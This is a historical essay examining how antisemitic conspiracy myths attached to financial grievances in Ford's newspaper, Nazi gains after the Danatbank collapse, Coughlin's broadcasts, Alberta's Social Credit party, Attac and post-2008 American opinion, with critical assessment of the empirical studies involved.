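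Ford hated bankers and had kept his company largely free of them. He regarded farms and factories as honest and finance as a parasite on both, which is close to the mistake Postone described. Many of his readers had more pressing troubles. Crop prices collapsed in 1920, and farmers who had borrowed to buy land during the First World War struggled to repay their loans. The *Independent* blamed Jews for the farmers' difficulties, the Federal Reserve, jazz and crooked baseball games. Readers who worried about powerful employers had reason to worry about Ford himself, whose company had sent investigators into workers' homes to check how they lived.

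The articles relied on the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that a Russian newspaper first published in 1903. It purports to record secret meetings at which Jewish leaders planned to rule the world through banks, newspapers and political unrest. Its forgers copied long passages from an 1864 French satire on Napoleon III that was not about Jews. Herman Bernstein, an American journalist, exposed the fraud in *The History of a Lie* in 1921, and the London *Times* identified the French original that August. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Herman Bernstein Relates Events Preceding Suit Against Henry Ford*, Bernstein recalled that Ford's spokesmen singled him out for attack only after the forgery had been exposed. He sued Ford for libel, with Samuel Untermyer, who had questioned Morgan for the money trust committee, as his lawyer.

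Ford had already explained in February 1921 why forgery did not trouble him, telling a reporter that all he cared to say about the *Protocols* was that "they fit in with what is going on". A text that predicts wars, strikes and financial crises will fit what is going on in almost any year, so no event could have counted against it.

### The Sapiro suit and Ford's apology

In April 1924 the *Independent* began attacking Aaron Sapiro, a Jewish lawyer who organized farmers' cooperatives. The cooperatives offered farmers a practical way to get better prices, because members sold their crops together and buyers could not play one farmer off against another. The paper described Sapiro's work as part of a Jewish conspiracy against farmers, when it could have asked whether his fees were too high or his contracts too strict.

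Sapiro sued Ford for $1 million in 1925. American law gave Jews as a group no remedy for the earlier articles, so he had to show that the paper had damaged him personally. When the case came to trial in Detroit in March 1927, the paper's editor, William Cameron, testified that he alone had decided what to print. Ford never testified. *This Day In History* accuses him of faking a car accident and hiding in a hospital to avoid testifying.

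According to The Henry Ford's *Jury for the Aaron Sapiro vs. Henry Ford Libel Suit*, a page from the museum that Ford founded, unsubstantiated stories spread that someone had offered a juror a bribe to find against Ford. The judge declared a mistrial before the jury reached a verdict, and blamed the press. Time magazine took its headline from the judge's words, *Justice has been crucified upon the cross of unethical and depraved journalism*.

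Ford now faced a second trial. In late May two of his friends approached Nathan Perlman, a vice president of the American Jewish Congress, who sent them to Louis Marshall, president of the American Jewish Committee. Marshall wrote an apology, which Ford agreed to release. The American Jewish Year Book printed it with a cover letter in Ford's name, dated June 30, approving the text. In the version in Time's *Apology to Jews*, Ford claimed to be "greatly shocked" by what he had found in his own newspaper's files. He retracted the charges and asked forgiveness for harm he had "unintentionally committed". His claim of ignorance is hard to believe, since the campaign had lasted seven years and he had defended the *Protocols* in person.

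Sapiro attributed the retraction to the trial. In the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Henry Ford's Condemnation of Prejudice Hailed by American Press*, he argued that the public resented Ford's failure to answer in court for what his employees had printed. Ford also had a new car to sell that year, and many Jews had stopped buying his cars. He settled with Sapiro in July. The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford and Anti-Semitism* confirms that Ford paid Sapiro and closed the paper at the end of 1927. Sapiro called the result "a decent and a manly retraction" in *Burying the Hatchet*, a newspaper report of the settlement.

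Even without a verdict, the suit therefore stopped the richest American source of the myth. But a German publisher had brought out Ford's articles as a book in the early 1920s and kept selling it after his apology. Baldur von Schirach, who led the Hitler Youth, testified after the Second World War that reading the book had made him an antisemite. In 1938 Ford accepted a medal from the Nazi government.

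Ford, one of the most powerful employers in the world, supplied a scapegoat for farmers' grievance and paid to print it. His paper's sales figures do not show how many minds he changed, because a dealer's customer might take the paper and never read it. A German bank failure four years after his apology is a better measure of the effect such a story can have.

### The failure of Danatbank

Danatbank was the second-largest bank in Germany. One of its borrowers, the textile company Nordwolle, had speculated badly and hidden the losses in a Dutch shell company. When Nordwolle went bankrupt in June 1931, its debts to Danatbank equaled 80% of the bank's own capital. Foreign depositors were already pulling money out of Germany after a large Austrian bank failed in May. Danatbank collapsed in July, savers rushed to withdraw their money from other banks too, and the government shut the banks.

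People had good reason to be angry at a bank that lent so much to one customer, though the other large banks do not seem to have lent more carefully. A limit on loans to any single borrower would have addressed the complaint, as would a public bank supervisor, which Germany created that September.

The Nazi party instead blamed Danatbank's head, Jakob Goldschmidt, who was Jewish. Joseph Goebbels told the party's propagandists to exploit the crisis, and local Nazi newspapers called Goldschmidt a "bank Jew" who had enriched himself from the bankruptcy. Mainstream newspapers also wrote about him far more than about other bankers. Dresdner Bank failed in the same crisis and also had Jews in senior posts, but its managers got hardly any more attention than before.

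Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, in *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022), used this difference to separate the effect of blame from the effect of hardship. No records of individual loans survive, so they used a 1929 handbook of 5,610 German companies to identify the bank that paid out each company's dividends, which was normally also its lender. They then calculated what share of the assets of each town's companies belonged to Danatbank's clients. They counted a town as exposed to Danatbank if this share was above average or if the bank had a branch there. By that definition, 46% of the 209 towns and cities they studied were exposed.

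They then compared how much the Nazi vote grew between the elections of September 1930 and July 1932. It rose by 17 percentage points in the average town. In exposed towns it rose by an extra 2.9 points, after adjusting for region, population and the shares of workers, Protestants and Jews. The Nazi vote had moved in parallel in the two groups of towns at every election before the bank failed, and unemployment had risen at about the same rate in both. This makes it unlikely that Danatbank had simply done business in places that were already turning to the Nazis.

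### Blame without extra hardship

Danatbank's failure made people poorer, but by one estimate lost income accounted for only about 7.5% of its effect on the Nazi vote. Average income fell by 14% between 1928 and 1934, and by about 8 points more in exposed towns. Dresdner Bank's failure did similar economic damage. When Doerr and colleagues estimated the effects of both banks together, Danatbank's presence cut a town's income by 6.5 points and Dresdner's by 6.9. Danatbank's presence also added 2.9 points to the Nazi vote, while Dresdner's added nothing measurable.

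The effect was also larger in towns with a history of antisemitism. Exposure to Danatbank added 6 points to the Nazi gain where antisemitic parties had won votes before the First World War, and 1.9 points where they had won none. There was a similar gap between towns with and without a record of pogroms, some of them as far back as the Black Death. A Jewish banker's failure helped the Nazis most in towns that had voted for antisemitic parties, though many Social Democrats had expected the politics of antisemites like Böckel to die out.

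Towns with a history of antisemitism gave the Nazis more votes to begin with, but their Nazi vote did not clearly grow faster than elsewhere after the crisis unless they were also exposed to Danatbank. This is what Glick's model would predict. Exposed towns also treated Jews somewhat worse under Nazi rule, on a combined measure of synagogue attacks, deportations and letters to an antisemitic newspaper, though that result is less certain statistically.

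The comparison between the two banks is clever, but they differed in more than their publicity. Danatbank's failure started the run, so it could have come to symbolize the collapse of the economic order, and people who blamed the bank or the republic might have voted Nazi without thinking about Goldschmidt. The stronger effect in towns with an antisemitic past makes this less likely, but only 44 of those towns had voted for antisemitic parties and 49 had a record of pogroms. The income figures are also crude. They compare 1928 with 1934, a year into Hitler's rule, and don't measure the hardship of losing access to one's savings. Some of the apparent effect of blame could be due to unmeasured hardship.

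The study's subtitle, *How Failing Banks Paved Hitler's Path to Power*, claims more than its main numbers support. An extra 2.9 points in 46% of the towns averages about 1.3 points across all of them, compared with an average Nazi gain of 17 points. The method can detect only differences between towns, so it would miss any votes the crisis won for the Nazis equally in all towns. The Nazi party's newspaper described the summer of 1931 as the turning point with middle-class voters, which may be right, but a comparison of towns can't confirm it.

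In Germany the myth reached the third degree of capture within two years of the bank failure, when the Nazis took over the state and began to pass laws against Jews, none of which made banks safer.

### Father Coughlin's turn against the Jews

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in the Detroit suburb of Royal Oak, began broadcasting in 1926. He started with religious programs, some of them for children, and moved on to economics when the Depression came. After CBS dropped him in 1931, he bought time from individual stations and built his own network. In a 1938 Gallup poll, about 27% of Americans recalled listening to him regularly before the 1936 election, which suggests an audience of more than 30 million.

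At first, most of Coughlin's proposals concerned money. Like the Populists, he wanted more of it in circulation and a larger role for silver, and his ideas had something in common with Social Credit, a movement that took power in Alberta in 1935. In 1934 he founded the National Union for Social Justice, whose principles, reprinted in *Voices of Protest* (Brinkley, 1983), included replacing the Federal Reserve with a government-owned central bank. That proposal was structural criticism, but Coughlin also talked about "international financiers", a phrase that many listeners understood to mean Jews.

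Coughlin had supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1933, and early changes in monetary policy encouraged him. He turned on the president when more radical reforms did not follow. In 1936, according to the Social Security Administration's *Father Charles E. Coughlin*, he called Roosevelt a "great betrayer and liar" who had promised to drive the money changers from the temple. He helped set up the Union Party to run against Roosevelt, but its candidate, William Lemke, got less than 2% of the vote.

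Coughlin began campaigning openly against Jews after that defeat. In July 1938 his newspaper, *Social Justice*, began printing the *Protocols*. He answered the evidence of forgery by citing Ford's argument that events had borne the text out, which Ford had retracted eleven years earlier. In November 1938, days after Nazi mobs destroyed synagogues across Germany, he described Nazism on the radio as a defense against communism, which he blamed on Jews. He accused Kuhn, Loeb & Co., Jacob Schiff's old bank, of helping to pay for the Russian Revolution.

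Coughlin's campaign led to violence. The Christian Front, an organization he had encouraged, harassed and beat Jews in New York and other cities, but Congress passed no law against Jews. Coughlin gathered most of his audience by talking about unemployment and banks, and many of them had trusted him for years before he gave them the *Protocols*.

### Radio waves and hills

Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimated how much Coughlin's broadcasts changed people's behavior. His stations were mostly in large northern cities, which voted differently from the countryside anyway, so simply comparing places that could and could not hear him would be misleading.

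Wang solved this problem by using differences in terrain. Engineers can predict the strength of a radio signal at a place from the transmitter's power, frequency and height and from the land in between. Wang made this calculation for Coughlin's 33 stations in 1936, then repeated it as if the earth were smooth, to isolate the effect of terrain. Of two counties equally far from equally powerful transmitters, one might get worse reception because a ridge lay in the way. A ridge outside the county should have little other influence on how its residents voted, so a difference in the vote probably came from the broadcasts. The Depression had affected both counties, and Wang also adjusted for local unemployment, farming, radio ownership and past elections.

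Across 1,978 counties outside the South, a Coughlin radio signal one standard deviation stronger cut Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by 2.4 percentage points. Most of those votes went to the Republicans rather than to Coughlin's own party. The effect was larger where more people were Catholic. Radio stations that did not carry Coughlin had no similar effect. Wang also compared each county's vote in 1936 with its vote in 1932, before Coughlin had attacked Roosevelt, and found nearly the same effect.

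In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang put Coughlin's persuasion rate at about 28%, meaning that share of the listeners he could have won over turned against Roosevelt. An earlier study had put the rate for Fox News at about 11%. The figure for Coughlin depends on an estimate of how many people in each place listened, which is harder to establish than where the signal reached. When Wang included the South, where Coughlin had no stations and few potential followers, the estimated effect on the vote fell to 1.4 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

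These votes measure hostility to Roosevelt, and Coughlin's main complaint in 1936 was that the president had betrayed the poor. To look for antisemitism, Wang used FBI records of where the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization, had branches in 1940. About 6% of the cities in the sample had one. A one-standard-deviation increase in the strength of Coughlin's radio signal in 1939 raised the chance of having a branch by 10 to 12 percentage points. Places with better reception also bought fewer war bonds in 1944.

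The increase looks odd because it is larger than the average. After Wang accounted for distance and transmitter power, reception in otherwise similar cities usually differed by much less than one standard deviation, so few cities can have experienced an effect that large. A branch also needed only a few dozen committed members, so we can infer little about their neighbors from its existence.

To check whether Coughlin had simply been popular in places with Nazi sympathizers, Wang ran the same test on the Bund's predecessor, the Friends of New Germany, in 1934. Coughlin had not yet openly turned against Jews. His radio signal had no clear effect on where the group had branches, which supports the idea that the antisemitic broadcasts mattered. But only about 14 cities in the sample had a branch in 1934, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect about as large as the later one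 on the Bund.

Wang's method separates the effect of Coughlin's message from that of hardship more cleanly than the German comparison does, because the hills that weakened his radio signal did not cause unemployment. But it can't show which parts of the message had an effect, since anyone who heard him blame the Jews in 1939 also heard him attack Roosevelt and oppose entering the war. Neither study shows how much effect a cabal myth can have in good times. Voters in both countries were living through the worst depression in memory, and the same words might have had less effect on people who had jobs.

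### A priest, a broadcasting code and an archbishop

John A. Ryan was well placed to answer Coughlin. He was also a Catholic priest and taught moral theology in Washington, and he had argued for a living wage since 1906, so he was hard to dismiss as a friend of the banks. In October 1936 he defended Roosevelt in a radio speech that the Democratic Party paid for, and said Coughlin's monetary remedies were at least 90% wrong. Coughlin's admirers sent Ryan hundreds of angry letters. In December 1938 Ryan directly attacked the campaign against Jews in "Anti-Semitism in the Air", an article in the Catholic magazine *Commonweal*.

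Ryan showed Catholics that they could want higher wages and tighter control of banks without accepting Coughlin's story about Jews. There is little sign that he reduced Coughlin's following. In a Gallup poll that month, roughly 60% of Catholics approved in general of what Coughlin said. Roosevelt won easily in 1936, but he would almost certainly have done so without Ryan's speech.

Broadcasters had more effect because they controlled Coughlin's airtime. After his November 1938 broadcast, the New York station WMCA refused to carry him unless it could see his scripts in advance. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a code under which stations would stop selling time for discussing controversial issues, except to candidates during election campaigns. Many people believed the association wrote the rule to get rid of Coughlin. Few stations would renew his contracts, and he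 was off the air in 1940.

On paper, the code restricted the sale of airtime for opinion to anyone. That made it easier to defend than a ban on one priest, but it also affected people who had done nothing like what Coughlin did. For several years, stations cited it when they refused to sell time to labor unions. A rule that keeps a demagogue off the radio can also exclude people who have a better explanation of the same grievance.

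Coughlin still had his newspaper, *Social Justice*, which kept attacking Jews until the United States was at war. In 1942 the government barred the paper from the mail as seditious. On May 1 Archbishop Edward Mooney of Detroit ordered Coughlin to give up everything except his parish work, as Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin* recounts. He obeyed and remained the priest at Royal Oak until 1966.

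Wang found that counties with good reception of Coughlin's broadcasts in 1936 kept giving the Democrats fewer votes for more than two decades after he left the air. In surveys, people there were also more likely to connect the party with communism and with getting the country into war. The broadcasts had less effect in counties where more people could read, and Wang suggests that education may offer some protection. But more literate counties also differed from others in many other ways, and Ford's message reached people who could read.

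## Social Credit in Canada and the removal of its antisemites, 1935 to 1948

Radio stations and an archbishop silenced Father Coughlin from outside his movement. Alberta's Social Credit party, which had similar ideas about money, also took up the myth of a Jewish plot, but the party itself, while in government, removed the people who spread the myth.

The party took its name from Social Credit, a theory that the British engineer C. H. Douglas developed after the First World War. Douglas believed modern industry never pays people enough to buy what it makes. He wanted the state to create the missing money and give it to citizens as a regular dividend.

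### The gap between incomes and prices

Suppose a boot factory pays $60 to its workers and owners and $40 to a tannery for leather. It has to charge $100 for the boots to cover its costs, but its workers and owners have only $60 to spend. Douglas called payments to people "A" and payments to other businesses "B". He argued that every firm's prices have to cover A plus B but only A reaches the public as income, so people can never afford everything on sale. In this example, the state would have to supply the other $40.

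Economists objected that the $40 is also somebody's income. The tannery might pay $25 of it to its own workers and owners and $15 to a rancher for hides. The three groups then receive $60, $25 and $15, which add up to the price of the boots. Douglas replied that the tanners and the rancher got their money months earlier and had already spent it. But while the shops sell this season's boots, the tannery is paying people to make leather for next season's. As long as production is steady, incomes keep up with prices.

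People as a whole can still run short of money for other reasons. If households save more and businesses don't borrow the savings to invest, goods go unsold and firms dismiss workers. This was happening in the 1930s, and the economist John Maynard Keynes gave Douglas some credit for noticing it, though he considered him a minor figure among economic heretics. A dividend might well have helped during the Depression. But Douglas was wrong to think the shortage was permanent, and in an economy already producing all it could, extra money would mostly raise prices.

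### How the plot protected the theory

Douglas blamed Jewish financiers for governments' failure to adopt his plan. The historian Janine Stingel (1997) writes in *Social Credit and the Jews* that Douglas believed they manipulated money and politics to rule the world. In his book *Social Credit*, the movement's official handbook, Douglas endorsed the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion* and, like Ford, thought it hardly mattered whether they were forged. A 1942 pamphlet listed the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the London School of Economics among the conspirators.

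This gave his followers an answer to any objection. They could say that the financiers had trained any economist who found a mistake in the arithmetic, controlled any government that rejected the plan, and sabotaged any government that tried it and failed. Louis Rosenberg, who studied the movement for the Canadian Jewish Congress (CJC), the country's main Jewish organization, wrote in 1947 that Social Credit without antisemitism would be "like Hamlet without the Ghost". He thought its supporters needed the plot to explain why nobody had put their ideas into practice long ago.

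The political theorist C. B. Macpherson, whom Stingel cites, disagreed that Social Credit's economics required the antisemitism. He is right logically, since someone can believe that incomes fall short of prices without thinking about Jews. Rosenberg's remark is more convincing as psychology, because people who had promised a dividend for years had to explain why it had not arrived, and blaming an enemy was easier than giving up the theory.

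### Aberhart and the missing dividend

Alberta's farmers had suffered years of low grain prices and owed money to banks and mortgage companies, mostly based in eastern Canada. William Aberhart, a school principal and radio preacher in Calgary, promised every adult $25 a month. In August 1935 his new Social Credit party won 56 of the legislature's 63 seats.

The dividend would have cost roughly $10 million a month, and the province could not even pay its existing debts. It defaulted on some of its bonds the following April. Aberhart could not create the money either, because Canada's constitution puts banking under federal control.

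In the spring of 1937 some of Aberhart's legislators rebelled because the dividend had not come. He kept his job by giving much of his control over policy to a new Social Credit Board, made up of legislators from outside the cabinet. The board hired two of Douglas's associates from Britain, L. Dennis Byrne and George Powell, and recommended laws to regulate and tax banks and to restrict newspapers. The federal government canceled some of these laws and the Supreme Court struck down others. That October, police seized thousands of copies of a pamphlet that called for the extermination of nine "bankers' toadies", all opponents of the government. Powell and the party's whip went to prison over the pamphlet.

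Bankers did lobby against the laws, and institutions far from Alberta had blocked them. But the federal government had an ordinary legal reason to intervene, and the dividend would have been unaffordable even if every banker had supported it. The board used public money for propaganda about a supposed world conspiracy for much of the following decade, while the party's newspaper advertised Douglas's books.

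Alberta never passed a law against Jews, and Stingel stresses that the propaganda did not become a system of discrimination. The movement reached the second degree of capture, adopting the scapegoat, but not the third. Alberta had few Jews, and most Albertans had never met one.

### What the Canadian Jewish Congress tried

The CJC first tried private persuasion. In early 1942 Rabbi Solomon Frank of Winnipeg asked Aberhart about the antisemitism in the party's newspaper. Stingel recounts in *From Father to Son* that Aberhart seemed upset and promised to stop it if it continued. Frank insisted on keeping the conversation confidential, so the CJC could not publicly hold Aberhart to his promise, and the articles kept appearing.

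Aberhart died in 1943, and his protégé Ernest Manning became premier. In December 1944 two CJC officials met Solon Low, the leader of the national Social Credit party, who promised a public statement that would satisfy them. In the speech he gave a few weeks later, Low denied being antisemitic, then said antisemitism was spreading because people could see that "a disproportionate number of Jews" held powerful positions in finance and revolutionary politics.

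By early 1947 Rosenberg had counted antisemitic articles in 42 of the newspaper's last 106 issues. That winter Low, John Blackmore and another Social Credit member of parliament met CJC officials again. Blackmore told them that he and Low were the best friends the Jews had ever had. The officials complained that *Vers Demain*, the movement's newspaper in Quebec, had printed the *Protocols*. Low replied that he had first seen the text two days earlier, when he borrowed it from the parliamentary library.

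The CJC considered suing, but Canadian libel law protected individuals, not groups. Some CJC members in Alberta wanted to bring down the Social Credit government instead. They secretly passed about $2,000 from local Jews to the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation (CCF), a socialist party that was Social Credit's main rival. The donors had good reason to fear exposure, since Social Credit would have presented secret Jewish money for socialists as proof of the Jewish plot it alleged.

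In *Social Discredit*, Stingel (2000) blames the CJC's failure partly on its passivity. That seems fair for the early years, when its officials accepted one private assurance after another. But even a bolder organization could not have dismissed an editor or a cabinet minister. The Western Jewish Bulletin's *The Social Credit's darker side* (2001), a report on one of Stingel's talks, says the CJC learned a good deal from its failure. After the war it put less effort into changing antisemites' minds and more into laws against discrimination.

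### Manning's purge

Manning acted against the antisemites after they embarrassed him twice in a few months. In March 1947 the Social Credit Board published a report that named the financier Bernard Baruch and several other prominent Jews as examples of world plotters. The report did not call them Jews, but the *Edmonton Journal* pointed out that they all were. The report also questioned the secret ballot and majority rule. The CCF's leader in Alberta objected to spending public money on such material, and on April 1 Manning announced that his party repudiated antisemitism.

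In May a Montreal newspaper printed a photograph of Norman Jaques, a Social Credit member of parliament from Alberta, with Gerald L. K. Smith, a notorious American antisemite. Another paper quoted Jaques calling Smith "a truly great Christian gentleman". Jaques had spread stories about a Jewish conspiracy for years without attracting so much attention. Now even a newspaper in his own constituency turned against him, saying that western Canada had no time for "Jew-baiting". The CJC helped a little by supplying one Montreal paper with material about Jaques.

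Manning began the purge at the end of November. The party made John Patrick Gillese resign as editor of its newspaper and told his successor not to ridicule any race or creed. Manning also announced that the board would close in March 1948, at the end of its financial year. In December the newspaper stopped printing Jaques's articles. In February Manning dismissed Byrne, by then a deputy minister, and Ronald Ansley, the minister of education. Byrne had just written a final report in which he relied on the *Protocols* and accused the party of abandoning Douglas's principles.

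The purge did not hurt the party at the polls. In the provincial election of August 1948 it won about 56% of the vote, up from 52% in 1944, and again took 51 of the 57 seats. The CCF's share fell from 25% to 19%. This does not show that voters liked the purge, because prospectors had found a large oil field near Edmonton in 1947 and the province was becoming rich. Ansley and A. V. Bourcier, the board's former chairman, also kept their seats.

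That November the party's Alberta organization refused to accept Bourcier, Gillese and Gillese's former assistant as members. Their supporters protested at its annual convention. After a day of argument, about 300 delegates voted overwhelmingly to keep the three men out.

### Why he waited

Stingel gives Manning credit for the purge but not for its timing. Manning had been in the cabinet since 1935 and premier since 1943, so he knew what the party was publishing and could have stopped it during the war. In 1944 he denied that the party was antisemitic while promising to expose financial conspirators whatever their "color, race or creed". In Stingel's view, Manning acted only when it was politically and economically convenient. News of the Nazi death camps had made antisemitism a liability, oil money had reduced the demand for a scapegoat, and attacks on communists were more popular.

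People at the CJC disagreed at the time about whether the split was real. Rosenberg thought Manning and the men he removed differed only over how openly to attack Jews. Leonard Bercuson, who worked with the CJC in Alberta, usually described the split as real, though he too expected ordinary members to keep the beliefs they had learned.

Manning probably also wanted to remove a rival authority, a motive that had little to do with Jews. Since the revolt of 1937, the board and Douglas's associates had claimed the right to judge whether a premier was following true Social Credit. Manning removed both this rival and an embarrassment when he closed the board and dismissed Byrne.

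Manning's motives matter less to the result than his replacement for the myth, a "vicious financial monopoly" that he still said controlled the country's money. The phrase doesn't refer to anyone's ancestry, and a critic of concentrated banking could use it. But Manning left it so vague that listeners who had spent years reading about Jewish financiers could go on imagining them.

### How complete the purge was

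The expelled men formed the Douglas Social Credit Council, which had Douglas's support and accused Manning of selling out to Zionists. The council struggled to publish its newsletter regularly. In Ontario, a group allied with it won about half of 1% of the vote in the 1948 provincial election.

The Quebec branch, the Union des Electeurs, was much larger and already acted independently under Louis Even, the editor of *Vers Demain*. Manning had no power over it. Even claimed that Manning's side had sold out to the Jews, and Réal Caouette, the branch's member of parliament, accused the national party of serving a future Jewish and Masonic world government. The Union ran 92 candidates in Quebec's 1948 election and won about 9% of the vote but no seats. Some of the strongest resistance to the Union came from Catholic clergy, who objected mainly to its demagoguery and its attacks on church authority.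 Caouette later broke with Even and returned to the national party, and in 1962 his Quebec followers won 26 of the party's 30 seats in parliament.

Even the loyal part of the movement changed slowly. Days after the newspaper announced its new policy, the CJC got a copy of the *Protocols* from the newspaper's office, and the paper went on advertising Douglas's books through the summer of 1948. At the Alberta convention that November, Low proposed a resolution against "international political Zionism", which he grouped with communism and international finance as parts of one plot. The delegates removed the words about Zionism, acting on Manning's advice, according to Rosenberg. Low put them back a week later at a meeting of the party's national council, which approved them.

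The party never expelled Jaques. It nominated him again in December 1948, and he died the next month. Stingel finds only minor antisemitic incidents in the 1950s and 1960s, but some members still believed the myth of a Jewish world conspiracy. James Keegstra, an Alberta schoolteacher who ran for parliament as a Social Credit candidate, taught it to his students until his school board dismissed him in 1982. In 1987 he briefly became acting leader of what remained of the national party, and its previous leader had to force out his faction.

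### What an organized party can do

Manning could stop the propaganda because its producers depended on the party or the government for their positions. Gillese needed the party's newspaper, Byrne had a government salary, and the premier could dismiss Ansley from the cabinet. The party also had a membership list, so it could decide who belonged, and delegates could vote on the decision. In a movement without officers or members, such as Occupy in 2011, other people can argue with a man who brings an antisemitic sign or ask him to leave, but nobody can expel him.

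These powers applied only within the organization and could not make a member stop believing in the plot. They worked best in Alberta, where Manning controlled the government and dominated the party, less well on the national council, and hardly at all in Quebec.

An organized party can also give people who spread a cabal myth resources that a loose crowd lacks. For ten years Alberta's antisemites had an official board, a public budget and a newspaper. Party members who disliked the propaganda could do little about it while the premier tolerated it.

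Extremists are easier to keep out of a party than to remove once they hold office. Manning's son Preston, who founded the right-wing Reform Party in 1987, often cited his father's purge when he expelled racists from his own party. But according to Stingel, he told a Toronto synagogue in 1995 that Reform had let some small districts choose extremists because it was so anxious to run 200 candidates, and that it would have done better with 185.

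## The 2008 financial crisis, Occupy and the 5G arson attacks

In 2002, six years before the financial crash, German campaigners against unregulated finance were arguing about whether their own criticism could turn into antisemitism. They belonged to Attac, a network founded in France in 1998 to demand a tax on currency trading. Its German branch was a loose alliance of local groups, trade unionists, Christians and left-wing organizations. Nobody in it had the powers Ernest Manning had used to purge Alberta's Social Credit party.

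### Attac's argument with itself

On November 22, 2002, about 20 neo-Nazis joined an antiwar rally that Attac's Munich group had organized. Attac's mailing lists also carried posts from officials of a far-right party and from defenders of Jürgen Möllemann and Jamal Karsli, two politicians at the center of that year's main German scandal over antisemitism. In December Attac's coordinating committee responded with a discussion paper, and Jungle World published an abridged version as *Die Grenzen der Offenheit* (2003) ("The Limits of Openness").

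The committee declared that Attac's pluralism did not extend to racism, antisemitism or nationalism. It explained that a movement like Attac was exposed to them because globalization was upsetting people's lives, and people interpreted the upheaval through ideas they already had, which sometimes meant blaming foreigners or Jews. The committee concluded that criticism of finance must start from social and economic relations, never from persons. It also rejected any alliance of "honest" labor with "honest" national business.

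This rule applies Postone's argument to campaigning. Taken literally, it forbids too much, because it would rule out accusing a bank director of hiding losses, which is a criticism of what the director did. But it did give members a way to recognize when a leaflet portrayed speculators as parasites. The committee insisted that Attac Germany's own texts never did this.

A few weeks later, an Attac working group sent three speakers around 16 German cities to argue against the coming war in Iraq. *Attacke auf Rädern* (Bierl, 2003) reported that they also presented Israel as the real rogue state. In Cologne, a comparison between the 1982 massacres at the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps in Lebanon and the Nazis' destruction of the Warsaw ghetto almost ended the meeting. Most of the Cologne group refused to condemn the comparison even as a trivialization of the Holocaust, and some members left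 Attac. The comparison went beyond legitimate criticism of a government's actions because it cast Jews as the new Nazis.

In *»Antisemitismus gibt’s nicht nur bei Attac«*, an interview by Bierl (2003) that September, Astrid Kraus of the coordinating committee said that many of her colleagues agreed with the December paper. But the committee could not make it official policy for an alliance of independent groups, she said, and few members had discussed it. Attac had no agreed definition of antisemitism on which to base exclusions, and she doubted that a majority would ever support them. In Frankfurt, two Attac members and a few followers had worked with a right-wing citizens' group to oppose the transfer of the city's subway to an American company. The local branch eventually voted to remove the group from the campaign, but the group left before it was removed.

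Attac's general assembly took up the subject in October 2003. Around the same time, the weekly *Die Zeit* described a poster beside the stage at Attac's autumn congress. It showed a fat capitalist with a cigar lounging on a money bag in front of a sweating blond worker. Apparently nobody had objected. The reporter focused on the blond hair, but the slogan is better evidence because it denounced "interest slavery," a phrase from the Nazi party's 1920 program.

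The assembly declared that Attac's positions were not antisemitic and that Attac had no place for antisemites, and it promised a thorough discussion of whether antisemites could find support in Attac's arguments. In 2004 Attac's scientific advisory board published a collection of essays on the question. One contributor, Peter Wahl, wrote that it would be surprising if nobody attacked the movement, and asked what charge could be more effective than antisemitism.

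According to *Eine andere Welt ist möglich*, Knothe's 2009 study of the dispute, the German discussion stopped with that collection. Knothe concluded that Attac was not antisemitic, chiefly because it never identified speculators with Jews. But he saw no serious attempt to examine why the far right found Attac's language so easy to use. Attac Germany mostly treated antisemitism as other people's problem and criticism of itself as an attack. The Austrian branch was more willing to look for the problem in its own thinking, though its 2004 congress on the subject attracted little interest.

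Knothe's method makes this verdict look firmer than it is. He sorted 14 texts by whether they acknowledged the problem or denied it, and one of his signs of denial was the argument that criticism of Israel is not the same as antisemitism. An organization that had examined itself honestly and found little wrong would have looked defensive too. He also observed that the debate never reached the newsletter Attac sent to all its members, which is more damaging to Attac.

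The network continued to refine its rule. In a council statement, Attac (2012) warned against exploiting prejudice for quick success in mobilizing people, and ended cooperation with groups that worked with antisemitic ideologies or failed to distance themselves clearly from them. Attac's draft resolution *Zu aktuellen Auseinandersetzungen in der Bewegungslandschaft* (2021) repeated these limits. An undated paper in the files of Attac's scientific advisory board points out that a general consensus against the right cannot settle which allies to accept or how to frame a campaign. The Frankfurt members had needed that advice because they could oppose the subway deal and the far right in principle and still choose the wrong partner.

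### Who Americans blamed for the crash

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and in December the FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager who ran the largest Ponzi scheme yet discovered. News reports often mentioned that Madoff was Jewish. In *State of the Nation*, Malhotra and Margalit report a survey of 2,768 American adults that included the question "How much to blame were the Jews for the financial crisis?" Among non-Jewish respondents, 24.6% gave "the Jews" at least a moderate amount of blame, and 38.4% gave them at least a little.

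Critics responded so strongly that the political scientists Malhotra and Margalit published a reply, *Response by Malhotra and Margalit to Their Critics* (2009), on the academic blog Crooked Timber. Malhotra added the full results underneath.

| Blame given to "the Jews" | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 3.5% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| A lot | 4.3% | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| A moderate amount | 16.8% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
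| A little | 13.8% | 12.0% | 16.7% |
| Not at all | 61.6% | 56.0% | 64.9% |

Of the quarter who gave at least moderate blame, about two thirds chose the middle answer, which people often choose when they are unsure or not paying attention. Fewer than 8% of respondents gave a lot of blame or more. The survey used an online panel that a company had assembled to resemble the population. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the researchers put the share who gave at least moderate blame at 21% to 29%. A range that wide suggests that only about 450 of the survey's 2,768 respondents answered this question.

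The dispute was mostly about the word "the." Malhotra and Margalit had chosen "the Jews" because a respondent asked about "Jews" could reasonably say that many individual Jews had worked in finance. Their critics doubted that respondents would notice the difference. One reader compared the question to asking whether the Italians were responsible for organized crime in New York, since someone who answered "somewhat" might only mean that many gangsters had Italian names. Another replied that such an answer would still reveal something disturbing, because the respondent could have chosen "not at all." Among people without a bachelor's degree, 27.3% assigned at least moderate blame, compared with 18.3% of those with one, which could mean that people without a degree were more prejudiced or that they had read the question differently.

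Respondents blamed lax regulation, Wall Street firms and people who had taken out mortgages they could not afford much more than they blamed Jews. But the researchers did not ask about any other ethnic or religious group, an omission they regretted. If 20% of Americans would have given moderate blame to the Chinese or Catholics, the figure for Jews would mainly show that some people will blame anyone named in a survey.

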